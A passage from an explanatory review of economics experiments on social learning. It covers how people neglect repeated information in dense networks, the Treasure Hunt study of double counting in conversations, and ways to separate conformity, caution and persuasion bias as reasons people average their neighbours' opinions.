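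People who ignore repetition should do worse in dense networks, where the same early signals reach them through more routes. Before collecting the data, Dasaratha and He chose the accuracy of the last eight people as their measure. According to the 2018 draft, in sparse networks those eight guessed correctly 12.6% more often than people who see only their own signal, but in dense networks only 5.7% more often. Rational people with the same information should not have lost half the benefit. In a control treatment, where the guesses people saw did not depend on shared social information, seeing more guesses improved accuracy. The harm therefore came from the overlap between guesses rather than the number of guesses.

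Averaged over all forty people, network density made no significant difference to accuracy, because early guessers did better in dense networks. They had more guesses to learn from, and those guesses still contained little repetition.

This is good evidence that people neglect repetition, but not that they average opinions. Each person guesses only once, so nobody applies fixed weights round after round. Also, in Dasaratha and He's theory, people add up evidence instead of averaging it.

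### Real conversations

In all the experiments above, people could pass on only a guess. In *Treasure Hunt* (Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, 2015), by contrast, 789 students at a private American university could talk freely for four days. They had to answer three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. Everyone received suggested answers, each with a 57.5% chance of being right, and knew that most students had been given the right one. Anyone with three correct answers won cinema tickets. Students could change their answers whenever they logged in, and reported whom they had talked to.

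Talking made students' answers more accurate. In this sample, 55% of the suggested answers were right, compared with 61.3% of the final answers. Among the 370 students with at least one reported conversation, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 67%. Students gave a direct conversation partner's suggested answer about 40% as much weight as their own, and a partner's partner's about 11%. Suggested answers from further away had no clear effect.

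Mobius and colleagues looked for double counting by checking whether a signal had more weight when it could reach a person by more routes. The table gives the weights relative to a person's own signal, which has a weight of 1.

| Extra routes | Direct partner's signal | Indirect partner's signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 4 or more | 0.43 | 0.41 |

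The third column can rise steeply while the second shows no upward trend because people often fail to pass on what they hear. Mobius and colleagues estimate that a student passed on another student's signal about one time in five. An indirect partner's signal is therefore more likely to arrive if it has several routes. Going from one route to five raises the chance from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A direct partner's signal always arrives, so extra routes can only produce repeats. If people counted every repeat, four extra routes would raise the signal's weight by 80%, to about 0.75.

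Mobius and colleagues fitted a model with a number λ that is 0 if people never count a signal twice and 1 if they count every repeat. Their more precise estimate is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.06, which rules out full double counting. They conclude that people probably kept track of whose signal was whose, for example by saying "Anna's suggestion was Napoleon". The experiment did not record what anyone said, so this is an inference.

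However, when two students reported talking more than once, the partner's signal had about 60% more weight. The effect is only marginally significant, and students may simply have relisted the partners whose answers they remembered. But advertisers rely on this kind of repetition, and Mobius and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because only about 6% of conversation links involved any.

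The treasure hunt also made double counting easy to avoid, because signals travelled two steps at most and few people heard much repetition. Mobius and colleagues suggest that naive averaging is more likely where people discuss a topic so much that they lose track of its sources. The laboratory experiments are extreme cases, because people see all their neighbours' guesses but nobody can explain where a guess came from. In a star network, for example, a person at the edge could not tell the person at the centre that they had only changed their guess because of the centre's. The DeGroot rule may therefore describe people better when they see only each other's numbers or votes than when they can ask each other for reasons.

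### Telling motives apart

The Valencia data support a pattern of influence but don't show how or why individuals produced it. People who average because they mistake each guess for new evidence can make the same guesses in every round as people who average because they want to agree with their neighbours, so the influence weights fit both accounts. The weights would also stay the same if everyone gave their own opinion extra weight, as long as everyone did so to the same degree.

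The experiments' design makes conformity an unlikely explanation. The subjects earned money for accuracy, and in India they sat at separate stations, often in different buildings, without knowing who their neighbours in the network were. Agranov and colleagues' subjects moved towards their neighbours less than accuracy required, whereas a strong wish to agree would have made them move more. They seemed reluctant to change their minds, and Agranov and colleagues suggest that one way to account for this is a penalty for switching, much like the penalty that accounts for self-weight in the matching game. The experiments don't show how much conformity matters among friends or colleagues, because the experimenters had removed most of the reasons to conform.

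People who allow for their neighbours' mistakes can also look as if they are following a simple rule, because they should give their own signal more weight than each neighbour's guess. How much more depends on how often neighbours make mistakes, so one can check whether mistakes are common enough to justify people's caution. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, signals were right 70% of the time. If two more neighbours disagreed with a person's first guess than agreed with it, keeping that guess was best only if the person thought that at least 24% of first guesses went against the guesser's own signal. Fewer than 8% did. Doubts about other people's first guesses could therefore justify holding out only when opinion was almost evenly divided. Agranov and colleagues also found that people copied better-informed neighbours much less often than those neighbours' stubbornness could justify.

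Changing an experiment reveals more than comparing how well models fit its results. When Agranov and colleagues took away the central person's signal, other people trusted that person more. Someone who averaged with fixed weights, or who only wanted to agree with the central person, would have given that person's guess the same weight as before. The subjects must therefore have thought about where the guess came from. Grimm and Mengel's finding that information about the network matters also supports this.

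An experimenter could also keep the opinions the same and change their source. If people moved just as far towards guesses that they knew a computer had produced from real signals, a wish to agree with other people could not explain the shift. If they also moved towards a report that only repeated their own last guess, in a network simple enough for them to recognise the repetition, caution could not explain it either. Persuasion bias would then be the most plausible explanation.
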